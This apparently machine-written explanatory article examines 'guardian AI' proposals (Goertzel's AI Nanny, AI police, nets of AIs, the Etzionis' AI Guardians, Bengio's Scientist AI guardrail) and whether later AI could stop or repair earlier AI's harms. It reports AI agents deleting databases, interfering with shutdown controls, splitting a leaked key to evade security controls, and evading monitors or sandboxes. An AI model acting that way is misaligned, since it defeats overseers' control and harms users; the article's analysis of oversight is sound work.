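# Guardian AI: whether a later, benevolent system could counter the harms of earlier ones, and whether it would come in time

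## What a guardian AI is and why its timing matters

A guardian AI is an AI system meant to detect, stop or repair harm done by other AI systems, or to replace those systems. The term covers programs, already on sale, that watch a company's software agents and block the ones that misbehave. It also covers a hypothetical machine, far more capable than any person, that would keep dangerous AI from arising anywhere in the world. Writers on the future of AI have discussed such a machine since at least 2001. Many people hope more loosely that even if early AI systems do damage, AI will keep getting better, so a later system will put things right.

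Anyone who hopes that a later AI will repair the harm done by earlier ones must decide whether to keep using the earlier ones in the meantime. Suppose a firm uses an AI agent, a program that carries out long tasks on its own with access to files and accounts, and the agent wipes a customer database. A better model is due in six months. The firm can withdraw the agent now and lose the work it does, or keep it running and trust the better model to catch such errors and perhaps rebuild the missing records. Similar incidents have been reported. Mawson (2026), in *Rogue AI agents spark calls for jail time*, reported that the Vienna Agentic Incidents Database held 30 incidents since 2022, including deleted files and databases and agents that interfered with the controls for shutting them down. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, separately disclosed 53 cases in which agents uploaded users' images to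 outside platforms. A government that must either restrict a technology or let it run faces the same choice as the firm, but with more at stake and no way to restore what is lost.

### The terms

An *earlier system* is an AI, already in use or introduced before the guardian, whose faults or misuse cause harm. Examples include the agent that wiped the database and a chatbot that works as designed but helps a swindler write convincing letters. "Earlier" refers only to when a system comes into use, and the system may well be the best model available at the time.

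An AI is *aligned* if it reliably pursues the aims its designers intended. An AI can be capable without being aligned. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), the theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky gave the example of an AI trained to make people smile, which ends up with a goal it can satisfy by covering the solar system in tiny smiley faces. Mawson describes a milder, real case in which an OpenAI agent, while trying to obtain another team's work, published a secret access key on the code-sharing site GitHub and split the key into pieces to get past the security controls. A guardian AI with faults like these would itself cause the kind of harm it was meant to counter.

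*Superintelligence* means AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Such a system would design better drugs than the best chemists, draft better treaties than the best diplomats, and outdo the best people in other professions too. A program that beats every grandmaster at chess does not qualify if it can do only that.

An *intelligence explosion* is a period of very fast AI progress driven by AI doing AI research. The mathematician I. J. Good proposed the idea in 1965. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) described two opposing pressures on its speed. Every improvement makes AI better at finding the next one, but the easiest improvements come first. They thought the first AI with humanlike research ability might become superintelligent before researchers and governments had safety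 measures ready. If, for illustration, AI research ran at ten times its usual pace, a regulator who needed two years to write a rule would finish it after twenty ordinary years' worth of progress. The same acceleration would also bring a guardian AI sooner, so an intelligence explosion does not by itself mean that a guardian would come too late, but any part of the response that still ran at human speed would fall behind.

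A *shock* is an economic or political change that happens too fast for institutions to absorb. The usual examples are mass job loss and a seizure of power. The speed of the change matters more than its size. If a tenth of a country's office jobs disappeared over thirty years, retirement and retraining could absorb most of the loss. If they disappeared over eighteen months, unemployment offices would not have enough staff to handle the claims. In 2025, the philosopher William MacAskill and the researcher Fin Moorhouse warned in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that very fast AI progress would require decisions much faster than human institutions can make them, leaving little time to deliberate or learn from mistakes.

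Finally, the *offence-defence balance* is how hard it is to protect against an attack compared with carrying one out. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, observed that attack gained a large advantage over defence in the twentieth century, since no shield will survive a direct hit from a nuclear weapon. He did not think this was a law of nature, and said that at the limits of technology either could have the advantage. Where attack is easier than defence, a guardian merely as capable as the system it opposes will probably lose, so it needs either a large lead in capability or an early start.

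### Three claims inside one hope

"A later AI will fix it" contains three separate claims: that a later AI could stop a harmful system, that it could undo harm already done, and that it would exist and be in use soon enough. People often argue for one of these and assume the other two.

Stopping a harmful system is the most plausible of them at small scale. A monitor that cuts off an agent's access even a second before it would delete a database prevents the harm entirely. Stopping the system gets harder when it can copy itself or resist, or when the people running it want it to continue.

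Undoing harm depends little on the guardian's intelligence, which helps only where the damage is repairable and somebody has preserved what the repair needs. If the firm kept a backup, an ordinary technician can restore the database today. If strangers have copied users' private images, a superintelligence might trace and delete many of the copies, but it could not restore the privacy of anyone whose pictures others have already seen.

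The claim people most often leave out is about timing. In a blog post, Nelson (2008) compared two thresholds: the intelligence an AI needs to destroy humanity in pursuit of its goals, and the intelligence it needs to steer the future so that no AI ever does so. If an unfriendly AI reaches the first before a friendly one reaches the second, humanity perishes. The thresholds differ, so a friendly AI could be ahead of its rival in general ability and still be too late, because preventing every catastrophe may take more intelligence than causing one. Nelson had extinction in mind, which cannot be repaired. For lesser harms, deployment time also matters, since a guardian in a laboratory protects nobody until people have installed it where the harm occurs.

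In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that many problems besides alignment need preparation now. They are answering the argument that alignment is the only thing to prepare for. On that argument, a catastrophically misaligned superintelligence would take over and no other problem would matter, while people could use an aligned one to solve the other problems. The argument also leaves out the time before superintelligence arrives, when a shock caused by weaker systems could determine who owns the superintelligence, or whether anyone finishes building it.

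### A guardian that comes first

The early proposals instead made the guardian the first powerful AI. It would be in place before any dangerous one, so it would have no earlier superintelligence to fight.

*Creating Friendly AI 1.0* contains one of the fullest early versions of the idea. Yudkowsky hoped for a "Transition Guide", an AI above the human level and committed to human welfare. He thought it would probably set up what he called the Sysop Scenario, in which a single operating system would underlie the whole solar system, mostly unobtrusive but stepping in when anyone tried to coerce or torture another mind. He saw a danger in going without such a system, whether attackers or defenders had the advantage. If attackers did, and many AIs came into being one after another, each running its own community under its own rules, one would eventually be an aggressor and take over every community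 that lacked perfect defences. If defenders had the advantage, a tyrant could torment his subjects for ever because nobody outside could reach them. Yudkowsky concluded that safety required a single underlying system, but he added that this was a prediction, and that he would have no reason to want one if someone showed that neither danger was real.

By 2004 Yudkowsky was explicit that a friendly AI had to come first. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* defined success as solving the technical problems and launching a friendly superintelligence before anyone else built a self-improving AI without the same care. He thought that brute computing power helped only the careless builders. His view was nearly the reverse of the popular hope that a later AI will repair the damage done by earlier ones. That hope depends on a second chance, and Yudkowsky based his plan on the fear that there would be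 none.

In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2011) accepted much of the danger but rejected the remedy of building a massively superhuman AI that was sure to stay friendly, because nobody had any idea how to do it. He proposed an "AI Nanny", a mildly superhuman system with wide powers of surveillance and control, which would hold back dangerous technology for a limited time while people worked on the harder problem. He argued that the world needed something it could finish sooner, because technology was putting more destructive power into fewer hands and people were losing the ability to keep watch. Goertzel believed a concerted effort could produce the nanny in a couple of decades.

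That schedule depends on the nanny being much easier to build than Friendly AI. According to a LessWrong entry, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, both of the institute that Yudkowsky co-founded, held that a safe nanny would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of Friendly AI. If they were right, the nanny would not be ready much sooner. Goertzel replied to a similar complaint that the really thorny part is keeping an AI's goals fixed while it rewrites itself, and that his nanny would have a strong inhibition against rapidly changing its own intelligence. That is a fair point about one difficulty, but it leaves the problem of specifying the nanny's goals precisely, for which he admitted he had no perfect solution.

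Another approach relies on many AIs instead of a single guardian. In *Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem*, Turchin, Denkenberger and Green (2019) distinguished plans in which one AI prevents all dangerous others from those in which a net of AIs polices its own members. They compared the net to an immune system that stops a cancerous cell from growing without limit, and credited the idea to Elon Musk, OpenAI's 2015 founding statement and David Brin's vision of a society in which everyone can watch everyone. The net works if its combined intelligence stays well above that of any single rogue, which is more likely when AI improves slowly and many systems reach similar strength together. Turchin and colleagues conceded that even then, a rogue might act locally and very quickly, for example by releasing an engineered virus, before the others could react. They also recalled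 an older idea from computer security, a "beneficial" virus that hunts down a harmful one. Specialists had concluded that it would be no better than ordinary antivirus software, because it spreads much less than the harmful virus and does damage of its own.

The plan to build the friendly system first has since drawn criticism from people who share its aims. *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, a forum post looking back at the strategy of Yudkowsky's institute around 2013, includes the charge that the strategy predictably inspired others, including DeepMind and OpenAI, to join the race. If so, trying to build the guardian first shortened the time available to everyone. A commenter thought this unlikely, since DeepMind's founder probably expected the institute to fail, and suggested that the institute's public warnings about superintelligence had sped up the race more than its plan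 to build one. The exchange offers too little historical evidence to settle the question, but the mechanism is plausible and applies to any guardian that is also a powerful general AI.

### The return of the idea in 2026

In September 2026 the idea returned from a different source, as a commercial response to a series of security failures. In *The future is AI vs. AI*, an article for the news outlet Axios, Bomey and Sabin (2026) reported that executives and researchers in the industry saw more AI as the surest way to fix the problems AI had caused. Axios had just revealed that researchers were investigating tens of thousands of problematic incidents, while the public had heard of only dozens. Models had tried to bypass their guardrails, break out of sealed test environments and evade monitors. The executives wanted AI to help write the guardrails, to investigate and stop rogue agents, and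 to build safer training environments.

Their main argument is that a person who writes rules for a powerful AI has to foresee every unexpected way it might pursue its objective. One executive compared this to keeping a teenager in at night. A parent can forbid using the doors, the garage and the windows, but is unlikely to think of forbidding the teenager to build a bulldozer and drive it through the wall. A guardian AI might think of the bulldozer, but only if it is about as inventive as the AI it watches. Using a guardian also shifts some of the difficulty to whoever must check it.

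Speed is the other argument, and probably the better one. Begeek's *Agents IA* (2026) described a growing market for AIs that monitor and block other AIs, because agents now act too fast for people to follow. It also warned that attackers can fool the monitoring AIs too, so conventional security tools remain indispensable.

The chip maker Nvidia offers the most visible version of this approach. Its platform, described in *NVIDIA and over 100 partners launch open AI agent safety platform* (Daws, 2026), combines sandboxing, which confines an agent to a sealed-off environment while it runs, with monitoring built into the hardware. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told an interviewer that everyone had to hope AI safety was an engineering problem, since otherwise "it's not solvable", and added that companies would not keep advancing if they did not believe they could solve it. This is weak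 evidence that the problem can be solved, because companies in a race may press on without that belief, and the belief could be wrong. Nvidia also stands to profit from the approach. Bomey and Sabin quoted a market analyst who noted that security agents running beside working agents create new demand for computing, and Nvidia sells the chips that meet it. None of this makes the approach a bad one, but Bomey and Sabin cautioned that many firms could not adopt the new tools quickly, that some security teams were already overwhelmed, and that people would still have to set the priorities.

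The guardian AIs that the industry offers are more modest than what Yudkowsky or Goertzel had in mind. They exist at the same time as the systems they monitor, and they do little about harm already done.

As of December 2026, small guardians are available as products, but a large one is still only an idea. The best models, run as agents, can complete programming jobs that would take a skilled engineer more than a day. They have proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for generations. They also write most of the code at the companies that develop them and do a growing part of the research there, so AI is already speeding up AI research. Attackers benefit as well. Mawson cited a report by the AI company Anthropic on groups of agents that scout targets, break in and steal data with increasing independence. But no AI yet surpasses the best humans at nearly all intellectual work,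 and nobody knows how to make a very powerful one reliably aligned. Nobody has built a system that could find and stop an equally powerful hostile AI across the world's networks, let alone one that could reverse an economic collapse or a coup.

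## Deciding what the guardian would have to do

A guardian could detect harm, block a harmful action, shut a system down, replace it, or repair the damage. Most proposals cover only some of these jobs. In the earlier example of an agent that wipes a firm's customer database, a program that reads the agent's commands and raises an alarm would detect the harm, and one that can refuse the delete command would block it. Shutting the agent down requires control of every computer on which it runs, including any that hold copies of it. To replace the agent, the firm needs another that can do the same work. Repairing the damage depends on what data the firm has kept.

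Proposed guardians would need very different amounts of intelligence, access and power. They range from a machine that would govern the planet to a program that only returns a probability.

### Goertzel's AI Nanny

The AI Nanny is the most ambitious of them. Goertzel asked for general intelligence "somewhat above the human level", but he explained that this might mean as far above humans as humans are above apes. A machine that intelligent would count as a superintelligence, which is how Turchin and colleagues classified it.

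The nanny would watch the world through powerful surveillance systems, both online and in physical places. It would act through a huge force of robots, and through connections to robot factories, self-driving cars and the automatic controls of homes and buildings. Goertzel wanted it to hold an explicit set of goals and to choose whatever actions it calculated would best achieve them. He listed seven:

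- a strong inhibition against changing its built-in goals
- a strong inhibition against rapidly changing its own general intelligence
- a duty to cede control of the world to a more intelligent AI within 200 years
- a duty to help abolish disease, involuntary death and the scarcity of common goods such as food, water and housing
- a duty to prevent technologies that would threaten its ability to carry out its other goals
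- a strong inhibition against actions whose results a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew of them in advance
- a duty to keep an open mind when thoughtful people suggest that it has misread its goals

Goertzel offered this as a sketch of a class of systems, so it would be unfair to expect precise wording, but some of the gaps matter. The handover clause requires a more intelligent successor but does not mention safety. A more intelligent AI is also the kind of technology that could stop the nanny from carrying out its goals, so until the handover the nanny would have to distinguish the research that leads to its successor from the research it must suppress. Goertzel called the figure of 200 years arbitrary and suggested launching the nanny again for another couple of centuries if people had still not solved the hard problems by then. When a critic asked what would happen if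 people solved them after 20 years, Goertzel accepted that they would have to wait another 180, although "within 200 years" seems to allow an earlier handover.

Like the other early proposals, the nanny has to come first, which is a bigger difficulty for anyone hoping to counter the harm of earlier systems. When asked how it would recognise and stop a technology smarter than itself, Goertzel compared it to a highly intelligent person supervising a room full of chimps. When asked whether it would grab power as other AIs might, he answered that the arguments for expecting this apply to an AI competing with rough equals, and that the nanny would have no equals unless somebody got past its defences. Both answers assume that no comparable AI is already at large, though a nanny could probably deal with today's misbehaving agents.

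The guardian would also need more political authority than any institution has. Goertzel conceded that installing it would take a world government, "sort of", with either one party imposing it without asking anyone or the most powerful governments cooperating far more closely than they do. Imposing it would be a *pivotal act*, which means using an aligned AI to take a decisive step that prevents anyone from building a dangerous one. Turchin and colleagues thought a world government unlikely to appear peacefully under present conditions, but they could imagine countries giving up sovereignty if an AI-based computer virus devastated infrastructure or the first self-improving AI failed spectacularly. In that case, the guardian would be built only in response to a disaster, and so too late to prevent it.

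### Testing the five premises

Goertzel rested his case on four factual claims and one value judgement.

Goertzel started from the claim that halting technological progress isn't feasible. If the United States gave up AI, he argued, China and Russia would see an opportunity and carry on. Turchin and colleagues agreed that a ban would be hard to enforce in a divided world, and they thought it would need an agency with the power to use force. But they noted that about 200 factories made the world's processors, and that closing them might slow AI drastically, though existing computers might be enough to build it. The obstacle is therefore mostly political, and politics can change. In September 2026 Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI, said that humanity was "losing control" of the technology and needed guardrails similar to nuclear arms controls (BNN Bloomberg, *‘We’re losing control,’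 Canadian AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio warns*, 2026). A month later he and Geoffrey Hinton joined 400 scientists in calling for an international AI regulator (Nichols, *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*, 2026). Calling for a regulator is much easier than creating one, so Goertzel may yet prove right. But his premise is hard to reconcile with his remedy, because governments able to agree on a machine that runs the world could surely agree on the much smaller step of controlling chip factories. This objection fails only if one party imposes the nanny on the rest.

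The claim that ever smaller groups can do ever greater damage, with less skill and money, looks stronger than it did in 2011 because AI agents now carry out much of the work of a computer break-in. It holds less well for biological weapons, which Turchin and colleagues noted are harder to make and use than films suggest, and would probably kill the terrorists first. The claim also leaves out defenders, who get cheaper tools as well, so whether people end up less safe depends on the offence-defence balance in each field. Where attackers gain more, the world needs more protection, but that does not mean a single machine should provide it.

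Goertzel also expected people to lose the ability to monitor what technology was doing. This is partly true of AI agents, which already outpace their human supervisors. But outsiders also know little because some AI breaches are not made public. Nichols reported that, after several prominent security incidents, the scientists called in their letter for breaches to be disclosed. A law could require this without any new AI. People probably do need machine help to monitor agents that are too fast for them, but nothing in Goertzel's premise requires that help to be superhuman.

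Whether a nanny would be much easier to build than a friendly superintelligence is disputed, but one part of Goertzel's reasoning is clearly out of date. He thought that turning an advanced AI into a nanny would be manageable if the AI had an explicit set of goals, as in OpenCog, an AI architecture of the sort he was working on. He expected advanced AI to be built that way. He allowed that the job might be harder with a system whose designers barely understood its inner workings. That describes the leading systems of 2026, which are large neural networks that developers train to imitate human text and then reward for answers that people approve. An engineer cannot write Goertzel's seven goals into such a network and rely on them to govern what it does. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues wrote in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) that nobody yet knows how to set an AI agent's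 goals so as to avoid unwanted behaviour.

His value judgement was that a permanent or very long restraint on new technology is undesirable. Most people would probably agree about technology in general but disagree about particular cases, such as engineered plagues. Goertzel later widened the idea. In the abstract of a journal version, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012), he described a nanny that might either delay the Singularity, the runaway growth of intelligence beyond the human level, or prevent it for ever. Only one clause in the nanny's list of goals makes it temporary. If the machine misread that clause, the people under its control could not enforce it.

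Even if all five premises held, they would support only the need for more monitoring than people can manage unaided, and perhaps for some power to act on what the monitors find. They would not show that the nanny is the right tool for this. Several later designs try to do it with far less intelligence than the nanny would need.

### Narrow police and a net of AIs

Turchin and colleagues described four levels at which the nanny idea could work. Goertzel's version is the highest. At the lowest, a surveillance network with little intelligence enforces a universal ban on self-improving AI. Above that is a large international project, on the scale of the Human Genome Project, whose AI would rely more on stored knowledge and models than on flexible reasoning. They also mentioned running a copy of a human mind at high speed as an "AI king", which they admitted would be controversial.

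The remaining level is the "AI police", a set of narrow AIs that together watch for self-improving AIs and other dangerous developments. One might look for unusual electricity use at data centres, another track shipments of advanced chips, and a third search public code for signs of forbidden research. Each would need to be good only at its own limited task, without understanding the world as a whole. The natural places to watch would be large data centres, supercomputers and internet hubs, which Turchin and colleagues counted only in the thousands worldwide.

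Such a system is attractive because people could more easily keep control of it. Turchin and colleagues hoped for a "Goldilocks" path, on which the guardian is strong enough to control research but weak enough for people to control. Nobody has shown that such a path exists. Like hand-written rules, narrow programs cover only what somebody foresaw. Turchin and colleagues also suggested that building the guardian from opaque neural networks would prevent it from improving itself. This now looks doubtful, because opaque networks already do a growing share of the work of developing their successors.

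Limiting the intelligence of the police would not reduce the power they need. They must see into private data centres in every country, and somebody must be able to force a reluctant government to switch one off. Turchin and colleagues pointed out that even narrow AI could give a nuclear superpower a decisive advantage, for example by working out how to strike with little chance of retaliation. A country might gain worldwide enforcement powers this way, but doing so would alarm every other country. Turchin and colleagues warned that even intending to build an AI that would suppress all rivals could provoke a pre-emptive attack.

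A net of AIs, which Turchin and colleagues compared to an immune system, is meant to avoid that concentration of power. Each member can be less capable than Goertzel's nanny, since the net relies on combined strength. Its members need enough access to one another's activity to notice a rogue, a shared definition of what counts as one, and the means to cut it off from computers, money and networks. Competing companies and hostile governments have strong reasons to withhold that access. Members built in the same way might also share a blind spot, in which case adding more of them would help very little.

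Turchin and colleagues distinguished the net, whose members coordinate their goals, from an "AI-medium", in which intelligence arises from the interaction of many parts, as prices arise in a market. The researcher K. Eric Drexler proposed one version, a large collection of narrow but superhuman services in place of one agent. Some of those services could supply the surveillance needed to catch a rogue. The writer Gwern Branwen objected that a tool becomes more efficient when it can act on its own, so its owners will be tempted to turn it into an agent. The spread of software agents since then is good evidence for his view.

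### The Etzionis' AI Guardians

The sociologist Amitai Etzioni and his son Oren, a computer scientist, had more ordinary problems in mind, such as self-driving cars that learn to speed and advertising systems that show well-paid jobs mainly to men. In *Designing AI Systems that Obey Our Laws and Values*, published in Communications of the ACM, they gave the name AI Guardians to programs that oversee other programs. They argued for using AI to do this because AI systems keep learning after their release and may drift from their programmers' guidelines, are increasingly opaque, and make many choices on their own. The abstract of a companion article, *Keeping AI Legal*, concludes that without such help, auditors, inspectors and police cannot make sure that AI-guided machines obey the law.

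The proposed guardians come in several kinds. An interrogator investigates after something has gone wrong, for instance by working out whether sabotage, a design flaw or faulty AI caused a series of drone crashes. An auditor reviews decisions, such as the treatments a hospital's system recommends for patients in intensive care. A monitor in a self-driving car keeps it from copying human drivers who break the speed limit. An enforcer warns a military contractor that hackers keep getting into its computers. If the contractor ignores the warnings, the enforcer alerts the contractor's clients or suspends its security clearance.

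The Etzionis added "ethics bots" for moral choices that the law leaves to the individual. Such a bot would infer a person's values from records of past behaviour and use them to guide that person's machines, perhaps by steering investments towards green companies. The bot would need intimate access to personal data. The proposal also assumes that people want their machines to act as they themselves have acted, but someone who has always meant to give more to charity might not want a machine to copy their past giving.

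An AI Guardian has to be capable enough that the system it oversees cannot outwit or bypass it, but it does not have to be cleverer than that system. The Etzionis compared it to a household circuit breaker, which is much simpler than the wiring and appliances it protects and yet very reliable. The comparison works well when the guardian monitors something easy to measure, such as a car's speed or the number of records an agent deletes. It works badly for deception, because a circuit breaker responds to one physical quantity that nothing is concealing, while a deceptive system may conceal what the guardian needs to detect.

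Their guardians also need much less power than a nanny or a police force. Owners would install some and courts would use others. People would keep the final say, with an off switch on every guardian and every system it oversees. This makes the proposal easy to adopt piece by piece, but it offers little protection from an owner who does not want oversight or an AI that has escaped its owner's control.

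### Scientist AI as a guardrail

Bengio's Scientist AI separates intelligence from power more sharply than any of the other designs. It is meant to understand the world and estimate how likely things are, without pursuing goals or acting in the world. It has two main parts. A world model generates theories to explain the data, and an inference machine uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities.

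A developer can use the Scientist AI as a guardrail by placing it between another AI and the outside world, following a procedure Bengio and colleagues described in 2025. Suppose an agent proposes to delete some old records, and the safety rule forbids destroying customer data. The Scientist AI first works out the plausible meanings of the rule, since "customer data" might or might not include duplicates. It then estimates the probability that the deletion would violate at least one of those meanings. If the estimate exceeds a set threshold, the guardrail rejects the action, and the developer can hand the task to a simpler AI with tighter limits or to a person. Counting every plausible meaning makes the guardrail cautious, but it also produces more false alarms than any single reading would.

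The guardrail should also reject questions whose premises are contradictory or extremely unlikely. The probability of harm in a given situation is the probability that the situation and the harm both occur, divided by the probability of the situation. If the situation is impossible, this becomes zero divided by zero, and no answer is more correct than another. A clever agent might exploit this to get a dangerous plan approved.

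For this job, the Scientist AI needs to see each proposed action, with enough context, before the action takes effect. It needs hardly any power, and no robots or worldwide surveillance. But it may need a great deal of intelligence to foresee the consequences of a very capable agent's plans. The AI police, by contrast, would have enormous power but only modest intelligence.

Two features of the training are supposed to keep the system from developing goals of its own. First, because most text records what somebody claimed, the developers would relabel it that way. The system would learn from "this author wrote that the drug is safe" and not from "the drug is safe". It would then have to explain why people say things, instead of picking up their aims and habits as it otherwise might. Second, the training would never reward the system for what happens in the world after it gives an answer,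 so it would gain nothing by distorting a prediction to bring about some result.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) builds a formal safety argument from these features. To cause serious harm despite its own guardrail, the system would have to underestimate danger in a coordinated way across many questions. The paper argues that training is unlikely to produce such a system, because these patterns are very rare among all the possible ways of answering and training does not push towards them. The proof depends on assumptions about how training behaves and how rare dangerous predictors are. It covers only goals that arise inside the predictor, not misuse or honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. Those mistakes matter a great deal for a guardrail, because an honest predictor may rate a new kind of attack as safe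 if it has never encountered anything like it.

### What a threshold costs

The right threshold depends on cost. In an invented example, a firm's agents propose 100,000 actions a month, 20 of which would each do $100,000 of damage. When the guardrail blocks a harmless action, the firm loses $50 to the delay and the time a person spends checking and releasing it.

Let *p* be the estimated probability that an action is harmful. Letting the action through costs *p* × $100,000 on average, and blocking it costs (1 − *p*) × $50. Blocking is cheaper when *p* is above about 0.0005, or 0.05 per cent. The firm should therefore stop an action that has only one chance in 2,000 of doing harm. Suppose that the guardrail's estimates are accurate on average and sort the month's actions as follows:

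| Block when the estimated risk is above | Harmful actions stopped, of 20 | Harmless actions blocked | Total monthly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guardrail | 0 | 0 | $2,000,000 |
| 1% | 12 | 200 | $810,000 |
| 0.05% | 18 | 3,000 | $350,000 |
| 0.005% | 19 | 13,000 | $750,000 |
| Block everything | 20 | 99,980 | $4,999,000 |

The 0.05 per cent threshold is the cheapest, but only 18 of its 3,018 alarms are genuine, about one in 168. People who check such alarms all day may start releasing actions without reading them. If they wrongly released half of the 18 harmful ones, the monthly cost would rise to $1,250,000, and the firm would have done better with the looser threshold of 1 per cent and staff who paid attention.

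A false alarm can also do damage directly. The Etzionis cited drivers' complaints about automatic emergency brakes that stopped the car for no reason and endangered the cars around it. If each false alarm cost the firm $5,000, perhaps because it halted a production line, the break-even threshold would rise from 0.05 per cent to about 4.8 per cent.

For catastrophes, the same calculation gives a threshold too low to use. If an action could cause a trillion-dollar loss and a false alarm still costs $50, the guardrail should block the action when the chance of that loss is more than about one in 20 billion. No record of past events could show that estimates that small are accurate. A calculated threshold suits harms that are common enough to measure, but for unprecedented ones somebody has to set the limit by judgement and accept that it will stop a good deal of useful work.

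In their 2026 paper Bengio and colleagues used a slightly different rule, which compares the odds of harm if the agent acts with the odds if it holds back. The odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not. Suppose a failing disk gives the firm a 0.1 per cent chance of losing its data this month if the agent does nothing, and a 0.3 per cent chance if the agent runs a clean-up. The clean-up roughly triples the odds of loss, so a rule against anything that more than doubles them would stop it. (The paper states the rule in logarithms, where tripling the odds adds 1.1 and doubling them adds 0.69.) This comparison avoids attributing harm to an action when the harm was likely anyway. But it can be too lenient where the background risk is high. An action that raised the chance of loss from 10 to 15 per cent would multiply the odds by only 1.6 and would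 pass, although it adds 25 times as much risk as the clean-up. An operator would want a tighter limit in such cases.

### What exists of Scientist AI in late 2026

Bengio launched LawZero, the non-profit developing Scientist AI, in Montreal in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropists, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. In July 2026, LawZero (2026) announced a donation of computing resources from Nvidia for training and testing core components at scale. In September, LawZero (2026) announced that Canada and Germany would provide up to 300 million Canadian dollars. The money is to pay for a Berlin office and a computing partnership in Canada, according to *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (Soltys, 2026).

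The published work is still mostly theory. The July safety paper lists what the relabelling of text must achieve but gives no completed algorithm for it, and the whole training method depends on that step. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which announced the paper, only proposes experiments to test the assumptions. It also calls Scientist AI the "ideal solution" for monitoring the most advanced AI systems, a strong claim to make before running those experiments. In late November, LawZero's research page listed papers but no released model. One of those papers reports that existing language models from the Llama, Olmo and Qwen families can detect when researchers tamper with their internal activity. This is relevant to whether a model can tell that it is in training, but it does not test the guardrail. In early December, LawZero still described Scientist AI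 as in development.

A simpler product may come sooner. The 2025 plan included a short-term version that adapts existing language models to judge the risk of proposed actions. Bengio and colleagues acknowledged that these models are not perfectly reliable and may have picked up human-like aims from the text they imitate. The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* describes LawZero's immediate goal as a tool that attaches to other companies' models and restrains their worst tendencies. Such a tool could be useful, but it would lack the guarantees that Bengio and colleagues seek from a system trained from scratch.

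The researchers who proposed Scientist AI did not expect a guardrail to be enough against every threat. It can check only the actions routed through it, and a hostile developer would leave it out. In 2025 they wrote that humanity might need a safe superintelligence that could act in the world to defend it against a rogue one. They hoped Scientist AI could help researchers find out whether such a system can be built safely.

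### Much prevention, little repair

These designs operate almost entirely before or during a harmful act. If installed late, they could still stop an earlier system that was causing harm, provided they had access to it, but they would do little for people it had already harmed.

Goertzel's nanny comes closest to a repairer, since it must help abolish disease and scarcity. That duty would help many victims of an economic collapse, but it would not require the nanny to return stolen savings or undo a rigged election. The Etzionis' interrogator can find out why a drone crashed, which is often necessary before anyone can repair the harm, but somebody else has to compensate the injured. A Scientist AI might help researchers find a treatment for an engineered disease, but the researchers and hospitals would do the repair.

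The gap may reflect the harms these writers had in mind. Goertzel and Turchin were thinking of catastrophes that might leave nobody to help, so they concentrated on preventing them. The Etzionis were thinking of cars and hospitals, where courts, insurers and technicians already deal with the aftermath. Neither focus covers harms too large for those institutions but short of extinction, such as a sudden collapse in employment. None of these guardians is meant to repair damage on that scale, so anyone who expects a later AI to do it is relying on general-purpose AI in the hands of competent governments.

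| Design | Detect | Block | Shut down | Replace | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Nanny (Goertzel) | Yes, through worldwide surveillance | Yes, including the development of threatening technologies | Implied by its control of robots and infrastructure | Must hand over to a more intelligent AI within 200 years; no stated duty to replace other systems | Partly: must help end disease and scarcity, with no duty to undo particular harms |
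| AI police (Turchin and colleagues) | Yes, with narrow AI | Yes, by enforcing a ban on dangerous AI | Only with a state's power behind it | No | No |
| Net of AIs (Turchin and colleagues) | Yes, by watching one another | Yes, if the members act in time | Yes, if together they outmatch the rogue | Not specified | Not specified |
| AI Guardians (the Etzionis) | Yes, as interrogators, auditors and monitors | In some cases, such as a speeding car | People hold the off switch | No | They bring the faulty system back into line but do not undo the damage |
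| Scientist AI guardrail (Bengio and colleagues) | Yes, by estimating the probability of harm | Yes, above the threshold | No | Can trigger a switch to a simpler AI or a safer action | No, though it might help researchers find remedies |

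## Sorting the harms that can wait from those that cannot

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse set out a test for when it makes sense to leave a problem to a later superintelligence. They assumed that the superintelligence would be aligned, so if a problem fails their test, leaving it to a later AI that turned out to be weak or untrustworthy would make even less sense.

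### When waiting makes sense

Some problems can wait. If AI is about to speed up the search for new drugs, a laboratory gains little by hiring more chemists now to look for candidates by hand, because the AI will soon find far more than they do. Their work would help only the patients who need a drug before then. MacAskill and Moorhouse also put nanotechnology and techniques for reshaping people's preferences among the problems that can wait, since both will probably come late, although they wanted at least a few people to study them early.

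Waiting fails if the problem arrives before an AI that can handle it. For instance, AI that disrupts public debate may well appear before AI that can help to govern its use. Sometimes people can postpone the problem. An international agreement not to send settlement probes beyond the solar system would leave time to ask a superintelligence how settlement should work. Restricting a harmful AI system until a better one is ready would also postpone the problem.

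The chance to deal with a problem may also come long before the problem itself. Governments are now setting rules on autonomous weapons that could limit the size of the drone army a country builds years later. MacAskill and Moorhouse expected major new agreements on the use of outer space by about 2027, and noted that the last significant one had stood almost unchanged for nearly 60 years. A superintelligence that arrived in 2035 would inherit whatever precedents governments had set.

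Slow institutions cause a similar problem. In 2020, almost a month passed between Pfizer and BioNTech announcing the results of their final Covid vaccine trial and a key US meeting on authorising the vaccine. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggested that this was partly because such meetings required 15 days' public notice. A cleverer machine would not have shortened the notice period. Treaties and new agencies take years to set up, and replacing a head of government or a chief executive can take just as long. So the people in charge when a superintelligence arrives will probably be there because of choices others made well before.

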